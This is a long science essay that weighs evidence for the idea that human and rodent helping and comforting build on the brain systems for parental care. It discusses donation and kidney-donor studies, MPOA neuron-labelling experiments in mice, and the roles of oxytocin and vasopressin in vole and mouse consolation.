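Batson and colleagues came close to such a test in 2005. They asked undergraduate women to read a pilot article for the university newspaper about a volunteer helping Kayla with rehabilitation exercises for a badly broken leg. The article had four versions, identical except that Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, a 5-year-old dog or a 4-month-old puppy. The women then rated from 1 to 7 how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much empathic concern they felt for her.

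Participants rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her. Average concern was 4.25 for the student, 4.84 for the puppy, 5.22 for the adult dog and 5.42 for the child. Concern for the student was statistically significantly lower than for each of the others. Batson concludes that concern for strangers depends on how much they resemble one's offspring, and that similarity to oneself matters less.

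The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people feel concern only for those who resemble them. It is weaker evidence that this concern has a parental origin. A puppy is more infant-like than an adult dog, yet the women felt less concern for the puppy. Batson counts all pets as resembling offspring, which may be how people treat them, but this makes the prediction less specific. The women may also have thought that a student could look after her own recovery, while a child or a dog depends on others. It would have been useful to include an equally dependent adult, such as a student who could no longer feed herself. The women also only reported their feelings, so the result doesn't show whom they would have helped.

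Some adults have juvenile, or neotenous, features such as unusually large eyes or round faces. Vickers and colleagues cite studies in which people paid more attention to babies, young children and neotenous adults than to mature-looking adults, found them more attractive and helped them more. In these studies, two adults could have the same need while only one looked like an infant. A theory based on need could still explain the difference if people assume that baby-faced adults are weaker.

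Cries provide a test in which need and cost matter less. As Vickers and colleagues describe it, Christine Parsons and colleagues (2012) had adults play a version of Whac-A-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up. The adults played better and pressed harder after hearing babies cry than after hearing adults cry or birds sing. Nobody in the game needed help, so the players were not weighing costs. The cries seem to have prepared them to move, as the offspring care model predicts, but the game did not test whether they would have used that readiness to help someone. Nearly every theory also expects a parental response to a crying baby. The model's more distinctive claim is that similar signs in an adult have a similar effect.

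### Donations and the motor system

Vickers and colleagues tested the model more directly by asking people to give money away. Participants read short descriptions of charities. After two thirds of the descriptions, they received between five and nine tokens and chose how many to donate, knowing that they would get cash for any they kept. Twenty-nine adults did this in a brain scanner and 117 psychology students in a laboratory.

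The researchers wrote four versions of each of 12 causes. In one cause, a charity helped people whose boat had capsized. Depending on the version, the charity jumped in to save them, warmed them once others had pulled them out, made harnesses for future rescues or bought warming blankets. Jumping in is immediate and heroic, while buying blankets is preparatory and nurturant. In some of the other causes, the people helped were babies or young children.

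Participants gave 69.2% of their tokens to charities for babies and children and 56.4% to charities for adults. Donations rose by only about half a percentage point for each step on a seven-point scale of how immediate the help seemed, and by a little over one point per step for how heroic it seemed. The victim's age therefore mattered far more than immediacy. Participants even gave less to adults who would die without a rescue than to children who needed long-term care. Vickers and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not calculating where their money would do most good. That is reasonable, but the result also suggests that immediacy, which the model emphasises, has little effect when people are reading about charities.

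The result that Vickers and colleagues consider most important is that the extra generosity towards babies and children grew with immediacy when the help seemed nurturant, but not when it seemed heroic. But participants rated all the charities for babies and children as nurturant, even those the researchers had written as heroic, so the data contain no clear case of heroic help for a baby.

The interaction also disappeared when the researchers controlled for any one of four other ratings: how much emotion the charity evoked, how far participants took the helper's perspective, and how important the cause seemed to society or to them personally. Vickers and colleagues think these reactions reinforce one another when people feel inspired to help. But perhaps people gave more to causes that moved them or seemed important, and immediate care for babies often moves people and seems important.

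While reading about the charities in the scanner, the participants who showed this interaction most strongly also had more activity in brain regions involved in planning and making movements. Some of the same regions were active when participants imagined reaching for an object and pulling it towards themselves, a movement chosen to resemble retrieval. Vickers and colleagues suggest that reading about a baby in immediate need prepares people to fetch it.

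The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare imagined pulling with another movement, such as pushing or escaping, so the activity may not be specific to retrieval. Participants might also have been preparing to press a button. The researchers argue against this partly because participants answered with the right hand while both sides of the brain were active, but they describe buttons under both hands in their method. Their better argument is that the activity came before the decision screen, though a participant who expects to donate can choose a finger early. Button pressing can't explain their finding that some movement-related regions contained more grey matter in people with a stronger interaction.

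Even if the activity reflects an urge to act, the action might benefit the helper. Vickers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who pressed a button harder while watching someone in pain had a weaker neural response to that pain, but they reply that the experiment separated action from helping, which normally go together.

Most importantly, the study does not show a clear link to the parental care system itself. The cortical regions it identified help people reach for ordinary objects such as cups, as well as for babies. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, was not significantly related to the interaction, although in rodents dopamine in the accumbens makes pups rewarding. With only 29 people scanned, correlations across individuals are also imprecise. Vickers and colleagues call their support preliminary and say the work needs repeating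 with other groups and in other contexts. There seems to be no independent replication so far.

Other studies of giving are no more specific. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain and body measurements, reports mixed results for the amygdala but a consistent link between altruistic acts and activity in the striatum and nucleus accumbens. The offspring care model predicts this link, but we would also expect it if people enjoy giving for any other reason.

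Hormones might offer a closer link. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reports that adults given oxytocin through the nose prefer infant faces more strongly, and that women given it respond more to infant crying. The evidence on donations is less clear. *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin* found no overall difference between oxytocin and placebo in how three brain regions active during donation connected with the rest of the brain. This result is only weak evidence against the model, because established parental care in mice hardly needs oxytocin.

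### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A person who gives a kidney to a stranger accepts the pain and risk of surgery for someone they may never meet. In *Amygdala–midbrain connectivity indicates a role for the mammalian parental care system* (2017), Brethel-Haurwitz, O'Connell and colleagues scanned the brains of such donors to find out whether the parental care system contributes to their altruism. In rodents, connections between the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain are critical for protecting vulnerable and distressed young. The researchers examined the activity and structure of these two regions in the donors, and they conclude from the connectivity between them that the parental care system plays a role in human altruism.

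The amygdala and the periaqueductal gray are better candidates than the motor cortex, because both contribute to parental behaviour in rodents. But they also contribute to fear, pain and defence, so a connection between them could serve any of these. The donors were scanned after giving a kidney, so a difference between them and other people might have arisen before or after the donation.

*The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* cites evidence that kidney donors are unusually sensitive to fearful faces and that psychopaths are unusually insensitive to them. Abigail Marsh, one of the researchers on the kidney donor study, has suggested that a fearful expression prompts help because it makes a face look more infant-like. If so, the donors' sensitivity would fit the offspring care model closely. But a frightened face also shows distress directly, so someone good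 at noticing distress would respond to it whether or not it looked like a baby's.

A later study supports a different explanation. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared patterns of brain activity in 29 kidney donors and 28 matched controls when they expected or felt pain themselves and when they watched someone else in the same situation. The two patterns were more alike in the donors. This suggests that donors take on other people's distress more strongly, which is closer to emotional contagion than to parental care. The finding also fits poorly with the donation study by Vickers and colleagues, in which activity in regions associated with empathy for pain did not track the main effect.

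Donors do not seem to be more caring in general, at least by their own account. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, they did not differ from controls in self-reported empathy or everyday altruism, or in how they preferred to divide money between themselves and others. The researchers caution that people answer these questionnaires by comparing themselves with the average person, which they may do badly. If the result is accurate, donors may respond unusually strongly to distress but otherwise be about as kind as other people. Preston's model is compatible with that, because it concerns responses to particular signs of need.

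### Planned giving, competent adults and passive bystanders

Kidney donation is an odd case for the model to rest on, because almost none of the features that should trigger the urge to help are present. Donors go through medical tests and usually have weeks or months to change their minds. The recipient is generally an adult they have not seen, and the donor lies still while surgeons operate.

Preston could reply that the urge begins when a donor first hears about somebody's need, and that deliberation sustains it. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she says that humans differ from other species in how long they can weigh the pros and cons. Batson's version of the theory explains planning better. He argues that human parental care is more flexible and more concerned with the future than parental care in most, and perhaps all, other mammals. Human parents book vaccinations and save for school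 fees, so a person who arranges to give a kidney may be acting on parental motives of this kind. But if human parental care has changed this much, experiments on pup retrieval are a poorer guide to it.

Help for competent adults is also hard to explain. People give directions to tourists and lend tools to neighbours who are neither vulnerable nor distressed. Preston doesn't need to explain all of this, since she allows for other mechanisms, but her model may then explain only a fairly small share of human helping. In Batson's experiment, concern for the injured student was still above the midpoint of the scale. In the donation study, charities for adults received about four fifths as much as charities for babies and children. Those adults were in need, so the model could explain some of the giving, but their need did not have to look like an infant's for people to be generous.

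Bystanders who do nothing present a different problem, because people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, even though the victim is just as vulnerable and distressed. Vickers and colleagues cite studies in which people watched a video of a woman falling. When the video showed more bystanders, the viewers' brains showed less sign of preparing to move. This supports the idea that readiness to act contributes to helping, but it doesn't explain why other people's presence reduces that readiness. A simpler explanation is that each bystander feels less responsible when someone else could help.

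Another possible answer, based on Preston's opposition between approach and avoidance, is that bystanders hold back when they are afraid or don't know what to do. But this can explain any outcome afterwards, because one can always say that approach was stronger in people who helped and avoidance in those who didn't. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's fear and confidence beforehand and use them to predict who will act.

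Parental motives might even keep some bystanders from helping. Schaller (2018) links the psychology of parental care with risk aversion, prejudice and moral judgment. A father holding his daughter's hand on the canal bank might be less willing to jump in after a stranger because he is thinking about his daughter's safety. So the model needs to specify whose signs of need a person will respond to when their own child and a stranger both need care.

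### What a theory of need or cost predicts equally well

A general theory in which people help more when the need is greater, and when they risk or give up less by helping, can explain most of the human results. It predicts that people will favour the young, who can do little for themselves, and respond to emergencies, in which delay is harmful. It also predicts that confidence will increase helping, because someone who knows what to do can expect to succeed at less risk.

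A few findings are harder to explain with a theory based on urgent need. Participants in the donation study gave more to children who needed long-term care than to adults who would otherwise die. Babies' cries made people press harder in a game in which no one needed help. Mature-looking adults also receive less help than neotenous ones, though a need theory could explain this if observers believe that neotenous adults need more help.

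Vickers and colleagues also argue that reciprocity can't explain generosity to babies, who can't return a favour. That is true of direct repayment, but someone who helps a baby may still gain a good reputation among adults.

In a more decisive experiment, participants would see adults in the same danger and learn how much help each one needed and how much effort and risk helping would involve. Only how infant-like the adults looked or sounded would vary. If participants then helped the more infant-like adults more, need, effort and risk would not explain the difference. Learned sympathy for children still might, since many societies teach people to protect the young, so even a clear result would not establish whether the response depends on the parental care system. Experiments that silence neurons in mice can address that question more directly.

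## Whether care for young and comfort for adults use the same neurons

Mice use some of the same neurons to groom stressed cagemates as they do to look after pups. In 2021, researchers in Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles traced comforting to a neural pathway that ends in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), which rodents need for parental care. In 2026, they silenced MPOA neurons that had been active while mice tended pups, and the mice then groomed stressed adults less. This is strong evidence that care for others is built on parental care in the sense that the two share neurons, but much weaker evidence that parental care came first.

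### A path for comforting that ends in the MPOA

Wu, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural control of affiliative touch in prosocial interaction*, stressed one mouse of a pair, for instance with foot shocks, and then returned it to its partner. Partners groomed stressed mice more than mice that had only been away. Odours from distressed mice could also prompt grooming. However, mice that had been restrained over a long period received about 11 seconds of grooming, not reliably more than the 9 seconds controls received, so the extra grooming seems to depend on the distress being recent.

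Information about smells passes through the medial amygdala on its way to the hypothalamus, so the researchers filmed neurons there through a miniature microscope. The neurons responded differently to stressed and unstressed partners, and their activity also indicated when a mouse was grooming its partner. When the researchers silenced a group of inhibitory neurons that make signalling molecules called tachykinins, male mice groomed stressed partners less.

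These neurons send signals to the MPOA. Stimulating that connection with light made both male and female mice groom their partners (93 trials in six mice). Stimulating the neurons themselves made mice groom even unstressed partners, though they groomed stressed partners more. So artificial activity can partly replace signs of distress, but other parts of the brain must also register the partner's state.

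The study did not show which MPOA neurons receive the signal. The amygdala might activate the neurons for parenting, or different neurons located among them.

### Parenting, comforting and the MPOA

In *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (Nature, 2026; abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*), Fangmiao Sun, Kayla Lim and colleagues first found that mice that did more parenting also groomed stressed adults more. According to UCLA Health, neither the mice's general sociability nor their self-directed behaviour explained this relationship.

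The correlation holds between individuals but reverses between the sexes. Virgin males are much less likely than virgin females to look after pups, yet males in the 2021 study groomed stressed partners for longer than females did. Whatever stops virgin males from caring for pups evidently doesn't stop males from comforting adults. The sex difference in grooming may depend on the test, since *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports that mice groomed stressed partners regardless of sex. Because stimulating the path to the MPOA had similar effects in males and females, any difference probably arises in how distress activates the path.

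The researchers then recorded MPOA neurons and found that some became active when a mouse met a stressed adult. Raising the region's activity increased grooming, and lowering it reduced grooming. According to the European Animal Research Association (EARA), the researchers used light to change the activity.

To find out whether the same neurons in the MPOA serve both behaviours, the researchers had to identify individual neurons by their earlier activity.

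### How activity-dependent labelling works

Activity-dependent labelling gives researchers lasting control over the neurons that were active during a particular episode. A widely used version works like this:

1. A neuron that has been very active briefly switches on a gene called Fos. Researchers use mice in which the same genetic switch also makes an enzyme that can edit DNA.
2. They alter the enzyme so that it works only in the presence of a drug, usually a form of tamoxifen.
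3. They inject a virus into the MPOA. It carries the gene for a protein that can silence neurons, but the gene stays locked until the enzyme edits it.
4. They give the mouse the drug and let it care for pups. Neurons that are active while the drug is present unlock the gene permanently, and the rest do not.
5. After a week or more, when the neurons have made enough of the protein, the researchers put the mouse with a stressed adult. They silence the labelled neurons and measure how much the mouse grooms.

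The researchers also need controls. For example, they can label MPOA neurons while a mouse explores a toy, then test whether silencing a similar number of those neurons has the same effect.

When Fangmiao Sun and colleagues silenced neurons that had been active during parenting, mice groomed stressed adults less. The researchers also labelled neurons that were active during comforting and found that mice needed these neurons to groom pups. The two results together are more convincing than either alone. The first result alone could mean that parenting activates a large part of the MPOA, including some neurons that contribute to comforting but not to pup care.

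The method labels any neuron that is active enough while the drug is working, which lasts for hours. During that time a mouse with pups also sniffs, walks about and rests against warm bodies, so some of the labeled neurons may be involved in these activities rather than in parenting.

### How much overlap would arise by chance

The abstract describes the neurons for parenting and comforting as "partially overlapping" but does not give the size of the overlap. The size matters because two unrelated behaviours will share some neurons by chance. Neither the abstract nor UCLA Health's account reports how many mice of each sex were tested or how much grooming fell.

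In an invented example, a researcher records 1,000 MPOA neurons and finds 200 (20%) active during parenting and 150 (15%) active during comforting. If the two behaviours drew on neurons independently, about 30 neurons (0.20 × 0.15 = 3%) would be active during both. An overlap of 90 neurons would be three times the number expected by chance. That overlap could be reported as 45% of the parenting neurons or 60% of the comforting neurons.

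But suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 neurons ever respond to other mice, whether pups or adults. The neurons active in each behaviour must then come from those 300. Even if the two sets are independent, their expected overlap is (200 × 150) / 300 = 100 neurons, so an overlap of 90 would no longer suggest a special link between parenting and comforting. To interpret an overlap, researchers therefore need to know how many of the same neurons respond during other social behaviour.

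The 2021 study includes a real calculation of this kind, although for the amygdala. Of 336 neurons that Wu, Dang and colleagues recorded, 55 were active when a mouse groomed itself and 39 when it groomed its partner. Ten were active during both, while about 6.4 would be expected by chance. An overlap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the two kinds of grooming share neurons.

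The overlap between parenting and comforting in the MPOA can be compared with the earlier figures for male mice, which were 20–30% between mating and parenting and about 70% when a male repeated one behaviour. If parenting and comforting share about 25% of their neurons, comforting is no closer to parenting than mating is. An overlap near 70% would mean that MPOA neurons respond to a stressed adult much as they do to a pup.

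The silencing experiments show that the shared neurons affect behaviour, which overlap alone can't show. A small overlap can still matter if it includes neurons that drive many others. But silencing can't show what the shared neurons contribute, and they might only help the mouse to groom.

### Grooming movements and pleasant touch

Mice make similar movements when they groom a pup and when they groom a stressed cagemate, so silencing the neurons for those movements would reduce both parenting and comforting even if the motives had nothing in common. The reverse labelling experiment is especially open to this objection, because the effect the abstract reports is on pup grooming. Carrying a stray pup back to the nest would be a better measure, since adults do not retrieve one another.

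There is some evidence for a shared grooming programme in the amygdala. Stimulating tachykinin neurons there made mice groom themselves as well as their partners. But in recordings, most amygdala neurons active during one kind of grooming were not active during the other.

An experiment by Kohl and colleagues suggests that shared movements are not the whole explanation. When they stimulated the connection from galanin neurons to the periaqueductal gray, mice groomed pups more, but they found no change in behaviour towards adults. If this connection controlled a general grooming movement, the mice should have groomed adults more too. However, the adults were not in distress, and the result applies only to galanin neurons.

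Fangmiao Sun and colleagues could also control both parenting and comforting through a path from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area. The corresponding connection from galanin neurons affects only how hard mice try to reach pups, so the shared path may have more to do with motivation than with movement.

Shared touch is harder to rule out as an explanation for the overlap. A mouse that grooms another feels fur, warmth and movement, whether the other is a pup or an adult. Jamieson and Kohl describe how the feel of a pup can reach galanin neurons in the MPOA through the posterior intralaminar nucleus, a part of the thalamus. Yuhan Sun and colleagues, also in Hong's laboratory, found that this nucleus became more active in adult mice that had received comforting contact. Some of the neurons that parenting and comforting share might therefore respond to friendly touch from any source.

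The timing of MPOA activity could help settle this. If the shared neurons become active when a mouse smells a stressed partner, before touching it, touch can't be what activates them. Researchers could also compare grooming that comforts with grooming that cleans, since mice clean glue off a companion. If silencing the shared neurons reduces comforting but not this cleaning, the neurons do more than produce grooming movements or register the feel of fur.

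### Does comforting reward the mouse?

Dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens when mice care for pups and when they comfort adults. According to UCLA Health, this suggests that helping is intrinsically rewarding. In Correio Braziliense's *Empatia* (2026), Hong compares the effect to the good feeling people report after acts of kindness. He contrasts this with a tendency to see helping as purely altruistic, as if it always required personal sacrifice.

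The contrast mixes biological with psychological altruism. Grooming a cagemate can lower the groomer's reproductive success even if the groomer enjoys it, and a rise in dopamine does not show what the animal ultimately wants.

The rise is not specific to care either. In another experiment from Hong's laboratory, described in The Transmitter, mice could poke their noses into either of two holes, one of which opened a gate to a companion. After a week the mice strongly preferred that hole, but they developed no such preference if there was no companion behind the gate. When the researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala, trained mice lost the preference.

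Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2021) found that these neurons make company rewarding through their connections to the MPOA, and that they promote dopamine release in the accumbens. The companions did not need comfort, so a path from the amygdala through the MPOA to the dopamine system can reward a mouse simply for being with another mouse. A mouse that comforts a cagemate might be getting this ordinary social reward, which could also be part of the reward of being with pups.

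### Other uses of the same region

Besides parenting, the MPOA's neurons with an oestrogen receptor contribute to mating and to torpor, a state in which an animal saves energy by letting its temperature fall. A behaviour is therefore not parental just because it shares a region with parenting. In marmosets, according to Jamieson and Kohl, the MPOA neurons associated with parenting partly overlap with those associated with mating, yet few people would conclude that mating is built on parental care.

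In *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors*, Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues (2022) studied the signalling molecule amylin and the MPOA neurons that have the receptor it acts on, the calcitonin receptor. Mice need this receptor for normal maternal care. When the researchers separated a female from her cagemates, the number of MPOA neurons making amylin mRNA fell by half within two days, and after six days they could detect none. The number recovered when she lived with other mice again.

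When a partition separated a female from companions she could still see, hear and smell, she bit at it, apparently trying to reach them. Activating amylin neurons increased this contact-seeking, and reducing either amylin or its receptor decreased it. Housing affected amylin mRNA, but restraint stress did not. At least one group of neurons for maternal care therefore also contributes to ordinary contact between adults, even when nobody is in distress.

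This result fits poorly with the idea of a circuit reserved for pups and others in need, but it is less clear whether it counts against a parental origin. Fukumitsu and colleagues present it as support for an earlier proposal about the origin of sociability in mammals, and Darwin thought that pleasure in company grew out of parental and filial affection. If he was right, neurons that first served parenting could now support both friendly contact and comforting. But the result would be the same if parenting and comforting had both developed from a general circuit for friendly contact.

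The best reply from Hong's group so far is its finding that general sociability didn't explain the correlation between parenting and comforting. This suggests that more than a liking for company links the two. But a correlation across animals can be specific to parenting and comforting even if many of the neurons involved aren't, because individuals may also differ in how strongly cries, smells or distress affect them.

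Jamieson and Kohl say that the overlap supports the hypothesis that helping behaviour builds on neural systems that evolved for parental care, and that it counts against a simple view in which each behaviour has its own circuit. On their account, the same neurons might contribute to several behaviours, and an animal's senses and internal state would determine which one occurs. A pup's cry and a cagemate's fear could then activate some of the same neurons but lead to different actions. Some comforting may not need the MPOA, since the vasopressin route that Geng and colleagues traced may bypass it.

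### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by silencing labelled neurons and testing behaviour that the original experiments did not cover. In the table, "parenting neurons" are those active while a mouse cares for pups, and "comforting neurons" are those active while it grooms a stressed adult.

| Experiment | Comforting reuses a circuit specific to care | Both use general social neurons | Both use neurons for grooming movements |
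|---|---|---|---|
| Silence parenting neurons and let the mouse work for access to a calm companion | No change | Less effort | No change |
| Silence comforting neurons and put a pup outside the nest | Slower retrieval | Slower retrieval | Normal retrieval |
| Silence parenting neurons and smear glue on a calm companion | Normal cleaning | Perhaps less cleaning | Less cleaning |
| Silence neurons active during quiet huddling and introduce a stressed adult | Little change in comforting | Less comforting | Little change in comforting |

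The first and last experiments are the most useful because they distinguish care from general friendliness. Jamieson and Kohl recommend recording the same identified cells over long periods and in different social settings, together with better labelling methods. This would remove much of the uncertainty about what a mouse was doing while the drug was active, and would show whether a neuron that responds to pups and stressed adults responds just as strongly to a mate or a rival.

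Pregnancy offers another test, because its hormones change how galanin neurons respond to pups. If comforting depends on these neurons, pregnancy should change how a female comforts a stressed cagemate, and removing the hormone receptors from the neurons should prevent the change. Comforting might decrease as the neurons become more selective for pups. No change would suggest that comforting relies on other MPOA neurons.

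### Which use came first

Even if parenting and comforting used exactly the same neurons, this could not show whether comforting reused neurons that first served parenting or parenting reused neurons that first served living with other adults. Parenting and comforting could also each have reused neurons that first served something older, such as mating.

Popular accounts pay too little attention to the possibility that the neurons involved in care first served mating. Fish and frogs also have a preoptic area, and it contributes to their mating. Because mating is older than mammalian parental care, some preoptic neurons probably served sexual behaviour before any mammal nursed its young. Parental care may itself have co-opted these neurons, and comforting could have drawn on their older functions directly rather than through parental care.

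Fangmiao Sun and colleagues write cautiously in their abstract that systems for offspring care "may have provided a scaffold" for support between adults. UCLA Health goes further and calls the findings the first direct neural evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis. The findings are direct evidence that parenting and comforting share neurons. The hypothesis predicted this and the experiment could have shown otherwise, so the result makes a parental origin more plausible, but only modestly, because the other evolutionary histories also predict shared neurons.

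Shared neurons also do not explain why selection favoured comforting, since the benefit could have come from helping relatives or from partners that helped in return.

Comparing species could show whether these neurons first served parental care or comfort between adults. The best comparison would be between close relatives that all care for their young but differ in whether adults comfort one another. If comforting arose by reusing parental neurons, those neurons should respond to pups in all of the species, but to stressed adults mainly in the species that comfort. Researchers would also need to study more distantly related animals that live in groups but never tend their young. If preoptic neurons in such a species made adults approach and calm a distressed companion, parental care in mammals would look like a later use of an older system for dealing with adults.

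## What oxytocin does in rodent consolation and emotional contagion

Oxytocin helps a mother give birth, release milk and begin caring for her pups, so it is an obvious candidate for linking parental care to comforting among adults, but the evidence is mixed. Prairie voles stop comforting their partners when a drug blocks oxytocin receptors in one part of the brain, but mice that have lacked oxytocin all their lives still comfort cagemates in pain as other mice do. Zebrafish, which do not look after their young, need oxytocin to catch fear from one another. Oxytocin therefore seems to affect how some animals respond to others' distress, but this role may well be older than mammalian parental care.

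### Consolation in prairie voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Both parents raise the young, and some grown offspring stay in the nest to help. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) housed voles in pairs and separated each pair for 24 minutes. On the day of the test, one vole spent this time in another room, where it heard five tones, each followed by a half-second shock to its feet. Its partner, the observer, stayed behind and did not witness the shocks. The researchers then reunited the pair and filmed them for 10 minutes.

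In one experiment, 12 male observers groomed their partners for an average of about 27 seconds after the shocks and about 14 seconds after a separation without shocks. They started grooming after about 80 seconds when the partner had been shocked and after about six minutes when it had not. Individuals varied a great deal, but when the researchers pooled the experiments that included both conditions, they found a moderate difference in grooming of about 0.6 standard deviations. Unfamiliar odours without shocks did not increase grooming, so the partner's distress mattered, not just its time away.

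The reunion also calmed the shocked voles. Those that spent five minutes alone after the shocks avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety, while those that spent the five minutes with their partner behaved like voles that had received no shocks. But the experiment compared being alone with a full reunion, so company or warmth might have calmed the voles as much as grooming did.

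Observers also showed signs of emotional contagion. They groomed themselves more, as their shocked partners did. When a tone that had preceded the partners' shocks was replayed, observers froze along with their partners, although the tone had never been paired with a shock for them. In pairs separated by a clear barrier with holes in it, the observers' levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rose and correlated closely with their partners' levels (R² = 0.82), though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only nine pairs. Observers that could touch their partners showed no rise, and Burkett and colleagues suggest that consoling a partner may reduce the observer's own stress.

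The shocked voles did not groom their partners more, which counts against the idea that a stressed vole simply grooms whoever is nearby. It doesn't rule that idea out, because the pain of a shock and the fear caught from a partner may affect behaviour differently.

Observer voles comforted mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates they had lived with since weaning, but not strangers, even though they groomed strangers as much as familiar voles when none were stressed. Other rodents are less selective. Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues unexpectedly found that mice groom distressed strangers (*Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, 2025).

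Prairie voles will look after unfamiliar pups but comfort only adults they know. This doesn't easily fit a simple version of the hypothesis that care for others is built on parental care. If their comforting grew out of parental care, something must have restricted it to familiar companions.

### Why meadow voles did not console

Meadow voles, close relatives of prairie voles, did not groom shocked partners more than unshocked ones. They do care for their young, so parental care alone is evidently not enough to produce consolation, which fits the co-option reading.

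But the comparison included only 12 male meadow voles, each of which had lived with a female for two days. Prairie voles can form a bond in that time, but meadow voles mate promiscuously, so the female may have been almost a stranger to the male, and prairie voles don't comfort strangers either.

The choice of males also matters, because male prairie voles help to raise pups, while male meadow voles normally leave this to the mother. If comforting depends on an active parental care system, we would expect male meadow voles that do not tend pups not to comfort adults either. Female meadow voles would be a better test, especially with companions they had grown up with. If they tended pups but did not comfort these companions, we could be more confident that the species differ in something other than parental care.

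### Blocking oxytocin in voles

To test oxytocin's role, Burkett and colleagues injected a drug that blocks its receptors into the fluid-filled spaces of male observers' brains. These males groomed their partners as usual before the separation but did not groom them more after the shocks.

The researchers then looked for the part of the brain where oxytocin has this effect. In observers that met a shocked partner, more neurons had recently been active in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that researchers have linked to empathy in humans. The neighbouring prelimbic cortex and the nucleus accumbens showed no difference. Injecting the drug into the anterior cingulate cortex of eight voles stopped their extra grooming, while injecting it into the prelimbic cortex had no effect. The 2019 review *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* reports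 that male mandarin voles also need oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex to console their partners.

Burkett and colleagues think empathy and pair bonding probably evolved from the mechanisms of maternal care, but their experiments did not test this. The location of oxytocin's effect in the brain gives the idea little support. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, reports that adding oxytocin receptors to the nucleus accumbens of female prairie voles increases their care for unfamiliar pups. So oxytocin seems to promote care for pups in one region and comfort for adults in another. A hormone can act on two separate circuits, just as adrenaline acts on both the heart and the lungs.

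It is also unclear what oxytocin contributes to consolation. It may help a prairie vole recognise its partner. According to *A narrative review on oxytocin*, mice without oxytocin fail to recognise their littermates, and giving them oxytocin restores this ability. If the drug made a partner seem like a stranger, a vole would not comfort it, and its normal grooming before the separation would not reveal the problem. The cingulate cortex experiment makes this explanation less likely, because in mice oxytocin supports recognition in the medial amygdala. But it would be useful to check whether voles given the drug in the cingulate cortex still prefer their partners to strangers.

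Oxytocin might also make a distressed animal less frightening to approach. *Oxytocin Promotes Accurate Fear Discrimination and Adaptive Defensive Behaviors* describes an experiment in which male mice received a shock whenever they touched another mouse. The next day they avoided other mice, but those given oxytocin before that day's test investigated as much as mice that had never been shocked. A vole whose oxytocin receptors don't work might therefore notice its partner's distress but stay away.

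Serotonin, like oxytocin, affects consolation through the cingulate cortex. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*, reduced comforting in mandarin voles by silencing the endings of neurons that release serotonin there. This circuit also affects sociability in general, so its role isn't limited to responding to need.

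### Grooming an unresponsive mouse

In the 2026 preprint *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons*, mice showed a response closer to rescue when they selectively groomed anaesthetised companions that had been in distress. Smell guided the grooming, which reduced the recipients' anxiety.

The grooming depended on oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus that connect to the olfactory tubercle, part of the brain's reward system. These neurons released oxytocin there just as grooming began. The oxytocin made tubercle neurons with a particular dopamine receptor less active, and mice groomed less when the researchers disrupted this effect. Activating the pathway was enough to produce grooming.

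An anaesthetised mouse is as helpless as a pup but does not call or struggle. If other mice's response to it comes from the parental care system, helplessness or a change in smell must be able to trigger that response without active signs of distress. The response could also be partly cleaning, since mice remove paint from anaesthetised mice. Grooming has been shown to reduce the recipient's anxiety, so it is useful to that mouse whatever prompted it.

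### Comforting without oxytocin

Mice can comfort a cagemate in pain without oxytocin. Geng and colleagues injected the main pain-producing component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where the mouse could not easily groom itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injured spot, mostly during the first 15 minutes. The cagemate groomed and licked less when the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, so it was responding to pain, not just to a puncture or the smell of venom.

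Male mice without the oxytocin gene comforted cagemates in pain as much as normal males did. Males without the vasopressin 1a receptor comforted their cagemates less, and their stress hormones did not rise normally near a cagemate in pain. When they could choose between a cagemate in pain and an unhurt one, they avoided the one in pain, whereas normal mice preferred it. The males without the receptor were otherwise normally sociable, no more anxious than other mice, and equally sensitive to pain.

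Geng and colleagues traced the effect of vasopressin through three parts of the brain:

1. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus release vasopressin into the central amygdala. Killing these neurons reduced comforting and prevented observers from matching a cagemate's stress.
2. Vasopressin excites neurons in the central amygdala that carry the 1a receptor. In slices of brain, it made 22 of 26 such neurons fire more, while oxytocin had no such effect. Reducing the number of receptors in the central amygdala impaired comforting, but reducing it in the paraventricular nucleus or the ventral tegmental area did not.
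3. The amygdala neurons send signals to the ventral tegmental area. Silencing this connection reduced comforting. Activating it made mice groom their cagemates and prefer the part of a cage where the activation took place.

Killing the amygdala neurons also reduced grooming of cagemates that had received foot shocks, so the path isn't limited to pain from venom. Activating the neurons made a lone mouse lick at the air, which shows that the path affects movement as well as motivation. Activation could also make mice groom unhurt cagemates, but they licked the injection site only if the cagemate was in pain. Other signals must therefore direct the licking.

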